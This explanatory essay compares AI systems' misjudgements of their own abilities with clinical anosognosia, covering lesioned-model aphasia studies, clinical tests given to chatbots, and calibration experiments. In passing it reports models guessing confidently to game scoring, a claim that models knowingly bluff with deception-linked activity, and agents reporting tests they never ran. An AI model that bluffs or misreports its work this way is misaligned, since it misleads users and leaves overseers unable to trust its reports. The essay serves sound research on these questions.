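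Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether models answer differently when told how they will be scored. They put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models, first plainly and then with the scoring rule written into each question, and scored both sets of answers with a one-point penalty for each error. With the rule stated, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 points per hundred questions, and Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22. Claude Opus 4.5 also showed the reverse effect. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told that only correct answers counted and that it should make its best guess, so it had evidently been declining questions it could sometimes answer.

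These results suggest that models make some confident errors because they treat ordinary questions like exam questions, but the problem remains. When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero even though the question stated the penalty. A program that declined every question would have scored higher. Either earlier training outweighs the instruction, or the models cannot tell their good answers from their bad ones well enough to follow it.

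The incentive argument therefore conflicts less with the clinical comparison than it seems to. It explains why a model might have learned to guess, but leaves open whether the model can tell when it is guessing. If training never rewards caution, that ability may not develop, and the incentive would then have caused its absence. The argument also concerns questions with known answers, so extending it to an agent that reports tests it never ran would require evidence that graders reward such reports.

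### Bluffing as the opposite of unawareness

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander makes the stronger claim that AI hallucinations are guesses made without shame. He remembers guessing on multiple-choice tests at school, but he never wrote "John Smith" when a history question asked for a name he didn't know, although doing so might have earned him about one extra point over his school career. Embarrassment stopped him, and he writes that AI systems have no shame. Someone who took a hundred trillion history classes and got a gold star each time an invented essay happened to be right would learn to invent essays.

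Alexander also cites research in which internal features associated with deception become active while a model is making something up. He infers that the model "knows what it's doing", as a bluffing student does. If so, the model's condition is nearly the opposite of anosognosia, because C.C. sincerely believed she was clapping, while a bluffing student knows he is ignorant and hides it.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten found weak points in both halves of the argument. One objected that the first stage of training does penalise bad guesses, because the model is adjusted more when it gave less probability to the word that came next. This weakens Alexander's version, which puts the incentive in that stage, but not the argument about tests. Another reader pointed to studies of human memory in which brain activity differed between true and false recollections, even though people endorsed both equally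 and did not know that the false ones were false. An internal difference between a model's true and false answers is therefore not enough to show that it is bluffing.

Alexander had considered a clinical comparison himself. In a comment that is evidently his, he explains that an earlier draft mentioned "Wernicke's", but that he now thinks it a red herring because he has no good sense of how training would encourage errors of that kind. He did not specify whether he meant the language disorder or the memory disorder of that name.

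### Patients feel, and models may not

Harnad's main objection is that neurological patients "really do feel". He compares their denials to the way people respond to the milder discomfort of a contradiction, as when a smoker makes far-fetched excuses when faced with the medical evidence. A system that feels nothing has no such discomfort to relieve. Harnad states that Claude does not feel, but he does not argue for this there. When Claude explained the patients' denials as a defence against threats to their sense of reality, he dismissed this as an empty pseudo-explanation and added that no one knows the mechanism of anosognosia or confabulation. Feeling may therefore matter less to the patients' denials than his contrast implies.

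Asking models whether they feel does not settle the question. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* tested three families of models, with 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters, and found that their denials of sentience registered as truthful. The paper points out that a speaker can be truthful, in the sense of not lying, and still lack self-knowledge. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about an experiment in which researchers compared a model's internal activity behind affirmations of consciousness with the activity behind denials. They used the comparison to choose what activity to alter, and when they altered it, the model's reports of consciousness changed accordingly. The experiment therefore showed that the reports depend on the activity that produces them, but left open whether they depend on any experience.

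Much of the comparison does not depend on whether an AI system feels anything. An examiner could grade an AI agent's account of its own work, like a patient's account of her paralysis, without knowing this. Feeling matters more for anosodiaphoria, because indifference normally means that someone could have cared. Fukui avoids the difficulty by applying the term only to behaviour. Feeling also matters to any theory that treats denial as protection against distress, and to what people owe the one who is unaware. A patient deserves care for her own sake, but an AI system's errors about itself cannot settle whether it does too.

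### Who is responsible for the error

A medical word can make a product's fault look like something that happened to it. *Worth Reading* (2026), a post on the ipSpace blog, calls the term "hallucinations" a marketing masterstroke for this reason. It suggests that people are not always responsible for hallucinating, but everyone knows who is responsible for a shameless guess, and AI companies would rather avoid that responsibility. A reader of Astral Codex Ten similarly thought "confabulation" sounded like an innocuous new name for a fault with a bad reputation. The work on incentives gives some support to this complaint, since companies choose which test scores to pursue.

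Medical language does not always shield the people in charge. Fukui frames part of his own results as iatrogenic, meaning that the treatment caused the harm. In any case, this complaint concerns how people use a label, and a comparison could be accurate and still serve a company's interests.

### Objections that defeat the comparison and objections that narrow it

If "anosognosia" is meant as a diagnosis, the absence of an injury is enough to refute it. Writers who use the term for AI systems mostly claim a resemblance in behaviour, which the absence of an injury does not refute by itself.

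Two findings would show that the comparison fails. The first would be that models stop making confident errors once the scoring and instructions no longer favour guessing, because the errors would then reflect a strategy rather than unawareness. So far, the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested have improved under a stated penalty but still guessed too much. The second would be that models' statements about themselves carry no information about the particular model, because there would then be no self-assessment to call mistaken. *Strangers to Themselves* comes close to showing this for descriptions of behaviour, though it found some garbled information in self-assessments.

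The other objections narrow the comparison without defeating it. If a model was never injured, there is no reason to expect it to recover. Because models also falsely deny abilities they have, the comparison applies only when they overclaim. If models feel nothing, "anosodiaphoria" (indifference to a deficit) can describe only their behavior, and theories that explain unawareness as a defense against painful truths do not apply to them. A company that describes a design choice in terms of illness deserves criticism whether or not its system behaves like a patient.

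## The view that the clinic offers a method, not a diagnosis

Objections about injury and feeling have little force against researchers who borrow the clinic's tests without its diagnoses. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) disabled parts of language models and scored the results for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language that brain damage can cause. They wanted to know what kind of breakdown follows when a particular component fails, and they say they do not think the models have aphasia. *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (2025), which introduced the scale they used, calls the models' faults "analogous, but not homologous" to human syndromes, meaning that the pattern of errors is similar but its origin is not. Fukui takes the same approach in using "anosodiaphoria" to describe behaviour alone.

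The approach works only if the tests remain informative when the subject is an AI system rather than a patient. Neurologists infer a faulty mechanism from a pattern of scores, and that inference has limits even in patients.

### What a dissociation can show

Suppose engineers disable different parts of a language model and give each damaged version two tasks. One has 20 questions that the undamaged model can nearly always answer. The other has 20 unanswerable questions, which the model should decline. The scores below are invented. "Lesion", the neurologist's word for an area of damage, here means the disabled part.

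| Version of the model | Answerable questions answered correctly (of 20) | Unanswerable questions declined (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 19 | 19 |
| Lesion A | 19 | 9 |
| Lesion B | 9 | 19 |
| Lesion C | 12 | 12 |

Lesion A on its own gives a single dissociation, because it impairs declining but not answering. Declining may simply be the harder task. If both tasks draw on one general ability and declining needs more of it, a mild loss of that ability will affect only declining. Similarly, someone with a bad cold may be able to walk but not run, even though walking and running don't use separate organs. The result therefore doesn't show that lesion A destroyed a component for recognising unanswerable questions.

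Lesion B is hard to explain in this way, because if declining needs more of the general ability than answering does, losing that ability should not ruin answering and leave declining intact. Lesions A and B form a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists have long taken as evidence that two abilities depend on separate mechanisms.

Yet a single mechanism could produce this double dissociation. Suppose the model answers whenever its confidence passes a threshold. Lesion A lowers the threshold, so the model starts answering questions that have no answer. Lesion B raises it, so the model declines many questions it could have answered.

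Dunn and Kirsner raised the general problem in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (*Cortex*, 2003). In a reply in the same issue, Kadlec and van Rooij drew on Dunn and Kirsner's 1988 framework, which identifies a stronger pattern that does imply at least two processes. In this pattern, the reversed association, scores on two tasks move together between some cases and in opposite directions between others. The table shows this pattern once lesion C is included. Between lesions A and B one score rises as the other falls, but between lesion C and the undamaged model both rise. No threshold gives lesion C's scores, because a threshold high enough to make the model lose seven correct answers would also make it decline nearly all the unanswerable questions. If the differences are too large to be chance, something besides the threshold must have changed.

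Two processes need not be two separate parts. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes how researchers systematically damaged a simple electrical system whose parts they knew, and argues that double dissociations in such a system typically will not reveal its parts. Roll and colleagues cite 1993 work in which Plaut and Shallice gradually damaged small neural networks and produced opposite deficits without separate modules. As *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* explains, the traditional inference from double dissociations to separate parts assumes discrete components, each with its own function, and damage that can affect one and spare the rest. Nobody designed language models that way, so researchers have to test the assumption before they infer a model's parts from its errors.

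Clinical comparisons also pose a statistical difficulty, because a patient's score counts as a deficit only relative to healthy people, and researchers often test only a few of them. *Wanted* (2003) sets out criteria for deciding when a single patient shows a dissociation, and argues against treating the average and spread of a small control group as exact values for all healthy people. Suppose five healthy people average 18 points with a standard deviation of 2, and a patient scores 14. The common method implies that about 2% of healthy people would score that low. Allowing for the small sample raises the figure to about 7%. Researchers who study language models can address this more easily by damaging many copies of the model at random and using those as controls.

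### Damaging language models on purpose

A stroke damages whatever tissue the blocked vessel supplied, and neurologists have seldom tested the patient beforehand. Izawa and colleagues' design avoids the second problem but is no more selective than a stroke, because quantization affects numbers throughout the model. In work on aphasia, researchers have targeted the damage more precisely, and they can compare their results with AphasiaBank, a large public collection of patients' transcribed speech. They focus on Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical but comprehension is relatively good, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense.

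Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* that damaged language models break down in ways that resemble aphasia in patients. They trained copies of two models on transcripts of each type of aphasia, identified the components that contributed most to that training, and disabled up to 2% of the components. They then scored the damaged models on the items of the Western Aphasia Battery that work as text. The battery's total runs from 0 to 100, and clinicians diagnose aphasia below 93.8. Disabling the selected components lowered the total more than disabling the same number at random. When Wang and colleagues asked one model with Broca-type damage "How are you today?", it replied only "Yes".

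The undamaged models, however, scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so a loss of about one point was enough to put either of them in the aphasic range. The total also measures the severity of a problem, not its type. In one of the two models, the Broca and Wernicke lesions led to similarly low scores. They separated more clearly in the other, a "mixture of experts", which sends each fragment of text to only a few of its many small sub-networks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this separation may partly reflect how the model routes text rather than a true division of language functions.

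Roll and colleagues looked at symptoms one by one. They set some or all of the values in one part of one layer to zero in five models of about a billion parameters each, and collected the output. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, marked each text for symptoms such as invented words or missing grammatical endings. They scored 6,000 AphasiaBank texts in the same way, including 1,000 from people without aphasia. Every type of symptom appeared in the models, but in very different proportions.

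| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Stuck repeating itself | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently. In a smaller set that speech-language pathologists marked by hand, 50 of 306 human texts fitted one of the classical syndromes, but none of the 255 model texts did. Some damaged models resembled some groups of patients more than others, as Wang and colleagues had found, but Roll and colleagues judged that the differences outweighed the resemblances. They infer that aphasia takes its familiar forms because of how the human brain is organised, not because language can break only in those ways. Part of the gap may come from their settings, because their models always chose the most likely next token, which encourages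 repetition. Small models may also be a poor guide to large ones, since Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms when they disabled a single layer in a seven-billion-parameter model.

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, compared a model's errors with damage in patients' brains. They first fitted statistical models to data from 214 stroke patients who took a picture-naming test and 184 who took a sentence-completion test. These models predict, from a patient's mix of errors of meaning (calling a sheep a goat) and sound ("sheeb"), which regions of the left hemisphere are damaged. The researchers then added random noise to one layer at a time of a 13-billion-parameter model that accepts images, gave it the same tests, and predicted brain damage from its errors as if a patient had made them. In 67.1% of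 the naming conditions and 68.3% of the completion conditions, the predicted damage matched the real damage of the five patients with the most similar errors better than that of five patients chosen at random. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for completion.

This test was unlikely to fail, because the statistical models had learned from these same patients which damage goes with which errors. They should give a roughly correct answer for any mix of errors that resembles the patients', even an invented one. Fridriksson and colleagues maintain that their method does not guarantee a match, but concede that one result, in which errors of meaning and errors of sound pointed to different brain pathways, may come from the patients' data and not from the language model. Two of them have ownership interests in companies that hold patents on the technique. The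 mismatch they found is more informative. Their language model made far fewer errors of sound than patients do, probably because it works with words and pieces of words instead of speech sounds.

The most favourable result comes from *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), which reports that damaging a model reproduced individual patients' whole mix of naming errors. Damage to early layers left the model unable to respond, damage to middle layers caused errors of meaning, and damage to late layers caused invented words. But picture naming allows only a handful of error types, so a researcher who can try many lesions has a good chance of finding a fit.

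*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether such matches last. The researchers had 11 models retell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, as AphasiaBank's speakers do. They trained a classifier to label texts as healthy speech, one of three groups of aphasia, or "model scrambles" (stray brackets, loops and other faults that only machines produce). Then they disabled attention heads, the units that gather information from other parts of the text, until the classifier gave the label they wanted. This worked in 54 of 66 attempts. One model with 101 heads disabled reduced the fairy tale to "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me", but still confirmed that it knew the story.

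A search that stops when the classifier labels a text as Broca's aphasia will end with a text that looks like Broca's aphasia, so the effect of the same damage on other prompts is better evidence. On those prompts, the damage still harmed the models' language, but the intended type of aphasia reappeared in only 1 of 184 answers. Broca and Wernicke lesions in the same model also typically shared more than half the heads of the smaller lesion.

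Steering gave a more lasting effect. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity while it read transcripts from patients and from healthy people, and took the average difference. When they added this difference to an undamaged model's activity as it wrote, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts. Removing the difference from damaged models did not repair them. It stopped 53 of 54 lesions from producing their aphasia-like text, but 52 of the resulting answers were scrambled, and removing a random direction worked almost as well. Steering shows that a model can represent how such a speaker sounds, but not that it contains a part whose loss would make it speak that way.

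These experiments all concern language and none measured awareness, but the same design would suit awareness too. Researchers could look for the reverse of the pattern that Izawa and colleagues suggested, which would be damage that makes a model worse at predicting its own scores but leaves its skill intact. The work on aphasia suggests that they should also try random damage of the same size and repeat the test on tasks they did not use to find the lesion.

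### Giving patients' tests to chatbots

A simpler way to borrow from the clinic is to give an undamaged system a test used on patients. In *Artificial Neuropsychology*, Vazquez (2023) asked whether language models were developing executive functions, using two versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models did the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle clinicians use to assess planning. The solver moves a stack of three disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Every model's solution got full marks for length, though the oldest model sometimes broke a rule.

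Since the puzzle was probably in the models' training data, Vazquez disguised it as a problem about cranes and water filters and relaxed the rule, so that a heavier filter could rest on a lighter one if it weighed no more than twice as much. This cut the shortest solution from seven moves to five, but GPT-4 still used seven every time. When a hint warned that the usual method would not give the best answer, GPT-4 used four moves, which is too few to solve the puzzle, and broke the rules every time. Five programmers averaged 0.94 out of 1 for solution quality without the hint and 0.95 with it, while GPT-4 scored 0.61 and 0. These models are long out of date, but the method is still useful because a familiar test can measure whether a model remembers the answer rather than whether it can plan.

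Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024), in *Age against the machine*, gave leading chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a 30-point screening test for early dementia on which 26 is the usual threshold for a normal result. ScienceAlert's *Scientists Tested AI For Cognitive Decline. The Results Were a Shock* reports scores of 26 for ChatGPT 4o, 25 for ChatGPT 4 and Claude, and 16 for a version of Gemini. ScienceAlert treats even the 26 as a sign of mild impairment, but the abstract of *Age against the machine* makes an exception for ChatGPT 4o. The abstract also says that "older" chatbots, like older patients, tended to do worse.

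That last comparison is misleading if taken literally, because an earlier chatbot has not declined; it was already less capable when its makers released it. According to Live Science's *Older AI models show signs of cognitive decline, study shows*, Dayan replied to critics that many had taken the framing too literally. The study contained jokes because the *BMJ* published it in its Christmas issue, but he wanted readers to take the findings seriously. He and his colleagues meant to show how human cognition differs from the way language models process information. On that account they were borrowing a method, though by speaking of "cognitive decline" they took the diagnosis too.

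A cut-off score such as 26 is based on experience with people. A badly drawn clock worries a doctor because people who draw one often also have trouble managing money or finding their way home. A chatbot that learned mostly from text may draw badly and still manage accounts well, or the reverse. The chatbots did poorly on the visuospatial and executive part of the test, but human norms don't show what else those failures predict. Some measures also mean something different for chatbots. Vazquez counted a shorter response time as better planning, and GPT-4 took about 20 seconds on the Tower of Hanoi while the programmers averaged 216 seconds. A person spends most of that time thinking, but a chatbot's time depends heavily on its hardware and the length of its answer.

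Adapting a test properly takes more than leaving out the items a chatbot cannot do. *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* notes that the questions and scoring of clinical batteries assume patterns of deficit that have no counterpart in text-only models. Its designers therefore worked with speech-language pathologists to rebuild a short clinical battery for text. Roll and colleagues report that the automatic scoring was checked against human experts on 561 texts from people and models. Wang and colleagues dropped the items that needed pictures or a clinician, but kept the cut-off that clinicians use for patients.

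### Executive tests and the place of damage

People who apply clinical tests of executive function to AI sometimes assume that a low score in a patient indicates a problem in the frontal lobes, and that a low score in a machine must therefore indicate a missing "frontal" component. In *Frontal Regions and Executive Function Testing*, Basso, Bosio and colleagues (2025) examined the assumption about patients. They tested 28 people with brain injuries, of whom 16 had damage towards the front of the brain, 6 towards the back and 6 in both areas. They compared the front group with each of the others on 25 measures of executive function, covering working memory, attention, inhibition, switching and planning.

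Seven of the 50 comparisons reached the usual level of statistical significance, where chance alone would produce two or three. In five of the seven, the patients with damage only towards the front did better, the opposite of what a frontal account would predict. After Basso and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, only the difference in how often patients reread a list of places while planning a route remained significant. They suspect that it too was a fluke.

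Basso and colleagues admit that a study with groups of six can easily miss a real difference, so theirs does not prove that the tests are useless for locating damage. But it fits the older finding that the Frontal Lobe Score flagged a quarter of patients whose damage lay elsewhere. These tests are sensitive but not specific, because each one needs several abilities at once. A card-sorting test, for example, also requires working memory and noticing one's own mistakes. If a low score cannot reliably locate damage in a brain, it gives even less reason to say which part of a neural network is at fault or missing.

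### A checklist for borrowed clinical claims

Anyone who uses a clinical test to make a claim about an AI system should be able to show that:

- the test measures the same ability in the system as in people, and the system has not simply met the answers in training;
- any cut-off comes from data on AI systems, unless the claim is only about how they compare with people;
- the failed task is not just the harder one, because other damage or another system shows the reverse pattern;
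- a single setting, such as a greater willingness to answer, does not explain both halves of that pattern;
- random damage of the same extent does not produce the same errors;
- the errors resemble patients' errors in their proportions and combinations, and the scoring has a category for faults that only machines produce;
- the pattern appears on tasks that played no part in finding it.

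## Whether AI systems misjudge what they can do and what they have done

Two questions from the bedside interview apply to AI systems almost unchanged. The examiner asks a paralysed patient whether she can raise her left arm and, after the attempt, whether she raised it. Patients with emergent awareness get the first question wrong and the second right, while C.C. got both wrong. Researchers similarly ask a language model how likely it is to solve a task, let it try, and then ask whether it succeeded. They can also ask an AI agent a simpler version of the second question, whether it carried out an action at all.

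### How a patient could feel a movement that never happened

One explanation of C.C.'s second mistake starts from how healthy people know that they are moving. *Modulation of Motor Awareness* sets out a proposal by Blakemore and colleagues, known as the comparator account. When someone decides to lift a hand:

1. The brain selects a motor command and sends it to the muscles.
2. From a copy of that command, called the efference copy, it predicts what the movement will feel like.
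3. When sensations come back from the limb, a comparator checks them against the prediction.

On this account, the feeling of moving comes from the prediction, before any sensation arrives. Two experiments on healthy people fit this idea. Benjamin Libet found that people became aware of moving a hand before the muscles began to contract. Haggard and Magno delayed a hand movement with a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex, and the delay had little effect on when people thought they had moved.

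In a patient like C.C., the brain still sends a command to the paralysed arm and predicts the movement. The damaged comparator does not register that no movement followed, so she mistakes the predicted movement for a real one. That failure alone would explain why she doesn't notice that her arm is still, but not why she claims to have moved it. *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors* traces the claim to movement-planning areas of the brain that the stroke spared. It cites evidence that patients' motor programs for the paralysed limb are comparable to those for the healthy one.

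*Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness* reports anatomical support from a 2005 study by Berti and colleagues, who found that anosognosia for paralysis was associated with damage to regions that monitor movement, such as the premotor cortex. Many of these patients also have neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space, which might have explained their unawareness. But one patient had anosognosia without neglect, and his damage overlapped with the area identified in the group comparison.

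In 2008, Fotopoulou and colleagues tested the role of intention in anosognosia. Four paralysed patients with anosognosia and four without it watched a rubber hand in place of their own left hand. The anosognosic patients were more likely to claim that a motionless hand had moved when they had tried to raise it themselves than when they expected the experimenter to raise it. They saw the same thing in both cases, so the difference probably came from the intention. The study had only eight patients, but the comparator account predicts this result and a general tendency to deny illness does not.

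Surgeons have also produced a brief version of the condition. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, patients performed a hand task during awake brain surgery and reported on their own performance while surgeons stimulated either the premotor cortex or an area that processes touch. Both kinds of stimulation stopped the hand, but only premotor stimulation left patients unaware that it had stopped. The same was true when patients reported afterwards. This is better evidence about cause than a stroke can give, because stimulation is temporary and the surgeon chooses where to apply it. It shows that the premotor cortex matters for noticing that a movement has stopped, though it does not directly show that patients mistook a surviving prediction of the movement for the movement itself.

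### Rival explanations and disconnected networks

Several older explanations don't involve a comparator. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes Weinstein and Kahn's view that unawareness is an unconscious defence against distress. They asked relatives and close associates what the patients had been like before the stroke, and found that those with anosognosia had more often coped by denial. Others have suggested that patients don't feel the limb's weakness, that they feel a phantom limb moving, or that general cognitive impairment keeps them from working out what is wrong. Karnath and colleagues disputed the anatomy and emphasised the posterior insula, a region deep inside the side of the brain.

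Defenders of the comparator account also have to explain why the false belief lasts. A failed comparison might make someone think that her arm had just moved, but it does not explain why she still believes this after doctors have told her otherwise and she has spent days unable to dress herself. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* that motor monitoring is only part of the answer. They compared brain scans of 95 patients with anosognosia for paralysis and 79 who were paralysed but aware of it, all with right-hemisphere strokes, and estimated which long-range connections the damage had cut in each patient.

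Disconnections in three brain networks predicted anosognosia. Disconnecting the premotor loop would interfere with monitoring movements and learning from failed ones. The limbic system contributes to emotion, memory and thinking about oneself. The ventral attention network helps people notice what matters, which would include evidence of their own paralysis. The best statistical model combined disconnections in all three networks with direct damage to three other structures. Disconnections predicted anosognosia better than direct damage alone, and the data were more than 150 times as probable under the model that included disconnections (a Bayes factor above 150). Pacella and colleagues conclude that patients cannot revise their beliefs about themselves, so their old belief that their body works dominates.

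Despite its size, the study has limits. Pacella and colleagues inferred the disconnections from the position of each lesion rather than observing them directly. Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues, who used a similar method in *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2020), call it indirect. Patients in the anosognosic group had all scored 2 or 3 on the bedside interview and those in the comparison group had all scored 0, which left out the doubtful patients who score 1. The anosognosic patients were on average 36 days past their stroke, so the results apply more to lasting unawareness than to the kind that fades within a week.

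The comparator and disconnection accounts can both be partly right. A failed comparison could start the false belief, and a failure to revise beliefs could preserve it. An AI system might have either fault without the other.

### Unawareness of one deficit at a time

The anatomy also shows that anosognosia is selective. *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness* reviews evidence that unawareness of lost sensation is associated with damage to the putamen, a deep brain structure involved in processing sensation, while unawareness of paralysis is associated with damage to other regions. *What is Mine?* (Invernizzi, Gandola and colleagues, 2013) describes five patients who denied that a paralysed limb was theirs but did not have anosognosia for the paralysis. Their strokes had spared most of the regions that Berti and colleagues had linked to anosognosia.

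Examiners therefore ask about each ability separately and compare the answers with another source. Often this is an informant, usually a relative or carer, who rates the same abilities. Della Sala and colleagues used drawings for this. For example, if patient and carer each rate the difficulty of twelve actions from 0 (none) to 3 (impossible), and the patient's ratings add up to 6 and the carer's to 30, the discrepancy is 24 points. Some discrepancy is normal, so clinicians also need to know how far healthy people and their relatives disagree. A carer's ratings may also be inaccurate if the carer is exhausted or pessimistic, or has never seen the patient attempt the action.

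Beccherle and colleagues describe another test, the errand choice test, which can be used to check whether patients misjudge tasks in general or only their own ability to do them. Patients see pairs of drawings, one of a task for one hand, such as combing hair, and one of a task for two, such as folding a sheet of paper. Anosognosic patients judged the complexity of the tasks as healthy people did, and misjudged only how difficult the tasks would be for them.

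### Overconfidence and discrimination

For an AI system the informant can be a set of automatic tests, which check whether the work is right and do not get tired. Two numbers then summarise its self-assessment. Overconfidence is the amount by which stated confidence exceeds the actual rate of success:

overconfidence = average stated probability of success − share of tasks solved

Discrimination is how well confidence separates the tasks that will succeed from those that will fail. Researchers usually measure it with a statistic called AUROC. Pick one solved task and one failed task at random:

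discrimination = chance that the solved task had the higher confidence + ½ × chance that the two were equal

A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The numbers can diverge, as three invented systems that each solve 50 of 100 tasks illustrate.

| System | Stated confidence | Overconfidence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every task | 40 points | 0.50 |
| B | 95% on 60 tasks (solves 45), 70% on 40 tasks (solves 5) | 35 points | 0.80 |
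| C | 50% on every task | 0 points | 0.50 |

System B has 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of one solved and one failed task. The solved task has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs, and their confidence is equal in 45 × 15 + 5 × 35 = 850. Counting ties as half gives 2,000 out of 2,500, or 0.80.

System C's confidence is right on average, but it doesn't show which answers to trust. System B is almost as overconfident as A but much more useful. If each success earns $1 and each failure costs $1, attempting all 100 tasks earns nothing, while letting B attempt only the tasks it rates above 80% earns $30. A user who knows a system's record can correct for overconfidence by requiring a higher rating, but can't fix ratings that don't separate likely successes from likely failures.

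An average can also hide individual errors that cancel out. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked 502 people to predict American football results. On average, people got 60.6% right and estimated that they had got 58.7% right. But the typical individual's estimate was 15.7 points away from their score, with some people guessing far too high and others far too low.

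Overconfidence can also arise without any special defect. Psychologists have found that difficulty affects people's accuracy more than their confidence. Anyone whose confidence follows difficulty only loosely will look overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. Overconfidence on a hard test is therefore weak evidence of anything like anosognosia.

### Can you do it?

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models could predict their own success. They showed each model 1,140 Python programming tasks and asked how likely it was to solve each one in a single attempt, without letting it try. They warned it that wrongly expecting to solve a task could lead to a very serious mistake. Separately, they had it attempt every task.

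Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated its success rate, though most could predict better than chance which tasks they would solve. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to make better predictions about individual tasks, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Most Claude models were still worse at predicting individual tasks than several of the other models. The researchers had to switch off the models' private reasoning, because a model that reasons first could solve the problem before making its prediction. The results may therefore not hold for models as people normally use them.

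In a second experiment, the models had to act on their estimates. Each played a contractor offered nine jobs in a row, earning $1 for correct code and losing $1 for incorrect code. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them, which meant that accepting every job would earn nothing on average and a model with perfect foresight would accept half. The model learned the result of each job it accepted, and the researchers told it in the instructions that accepting a job and failing meant it had been overconfident.

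By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. The better performers gained mostly by accepting fewer jobs, not by getting better at telling good jobs from bad, much as a stricter cut-off would improve system B's earnings. All the models still put their average chance of success above 50%, though they could not do half of the jobs.

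Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models acted consistently with what they said. A consistent contractor accepts a job when its chance of success is above some cut-off *p*, and at the cut-off it is indifferent:

*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

where *w* is the money earned so far and *u* is how much the contractor values it. Suppose the cut-off is 70% when the contractor has earned nothing. Setting *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1 gives *u*(−1) = −0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about −2.3, so losing a dollar counts for more than twice as much as gaining one. Nearly all the models' decisions fitted such a cut-off, and all the models were averse to risk in this sense.

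The models therefore chose sensibly given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. Their actions matched what they said, unlike those of the patients who deny their paralysis but stay in bed. This match makes it less likely that the percentages they stated were meaningless.

### Tests that do not ask for a rating

A model trained on many human statements of confidence could produce a plausible percentage without using any information about itself. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore adapted tests that psychologists use on animals, which cannot describe their confidence but can decline a hard trial. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) takes the opposite position, that models should be tested on whether they can put their own uncertainty into words. Both approaches are reasonable, because people who depend on a chatbot's answers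 need it to state its uncertainty, but finding out whether any self-assessment underlies those statements requires a test that a model cannot pass through words alone.

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on some questions. It then gets a series of similar hard questions and either answers each one or passes it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. A model with a usable sense of its own confidence should keep the questions it can answer and pass on the rest. Ackerman's (2026) slides from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, list 17 models from six companies. The questions covered science and general facts, in multiple-choice and short-answer form.

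Like the errand choice test, this design needs a safeguard, because a model might delegate long or technical questions because people find them hard. Its choices would then reflect the difficulty of the task rather than its own ability. Ackerman measured how closely delegation followed each model's own earlier errors after allowing for the question's length, subject and rated difficulty. For some models he also allowed for their estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Delegation still followed earlier errors in many models, and generally more closely in newer ones, but the relationship was weak. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the highest value for any model on any question set was 0.3, or nearly 0.5 when he used the model's uncertainty about its earlier answer instead of whether that answer was right.

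The models also followed misleading cues. Several delegated more of the questions that asked for a number, although they did better than average on those. Some rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. This was most common among OpenAI's models, and Ackerman suspects it comes from training. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher with its teammate than the stronger of the two would have alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another. These results suggest that the models had some information about their own limits but used it poorly.

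Ackerman's Second Chance Game shows a model a question it has already answered, without its answer, and tells it that the answer was wrong and that it should choose another. To succeed, the model must work out what it would have said and avoid it. Because models sometimes change an answer for no reason, he also ran a version that told the model its first answer had been "lost in transmission". A model that changes 20% of its answers in that version and 60% in the real game has made 40 of the 80 points of possible improvement, which gives it a score of 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5.

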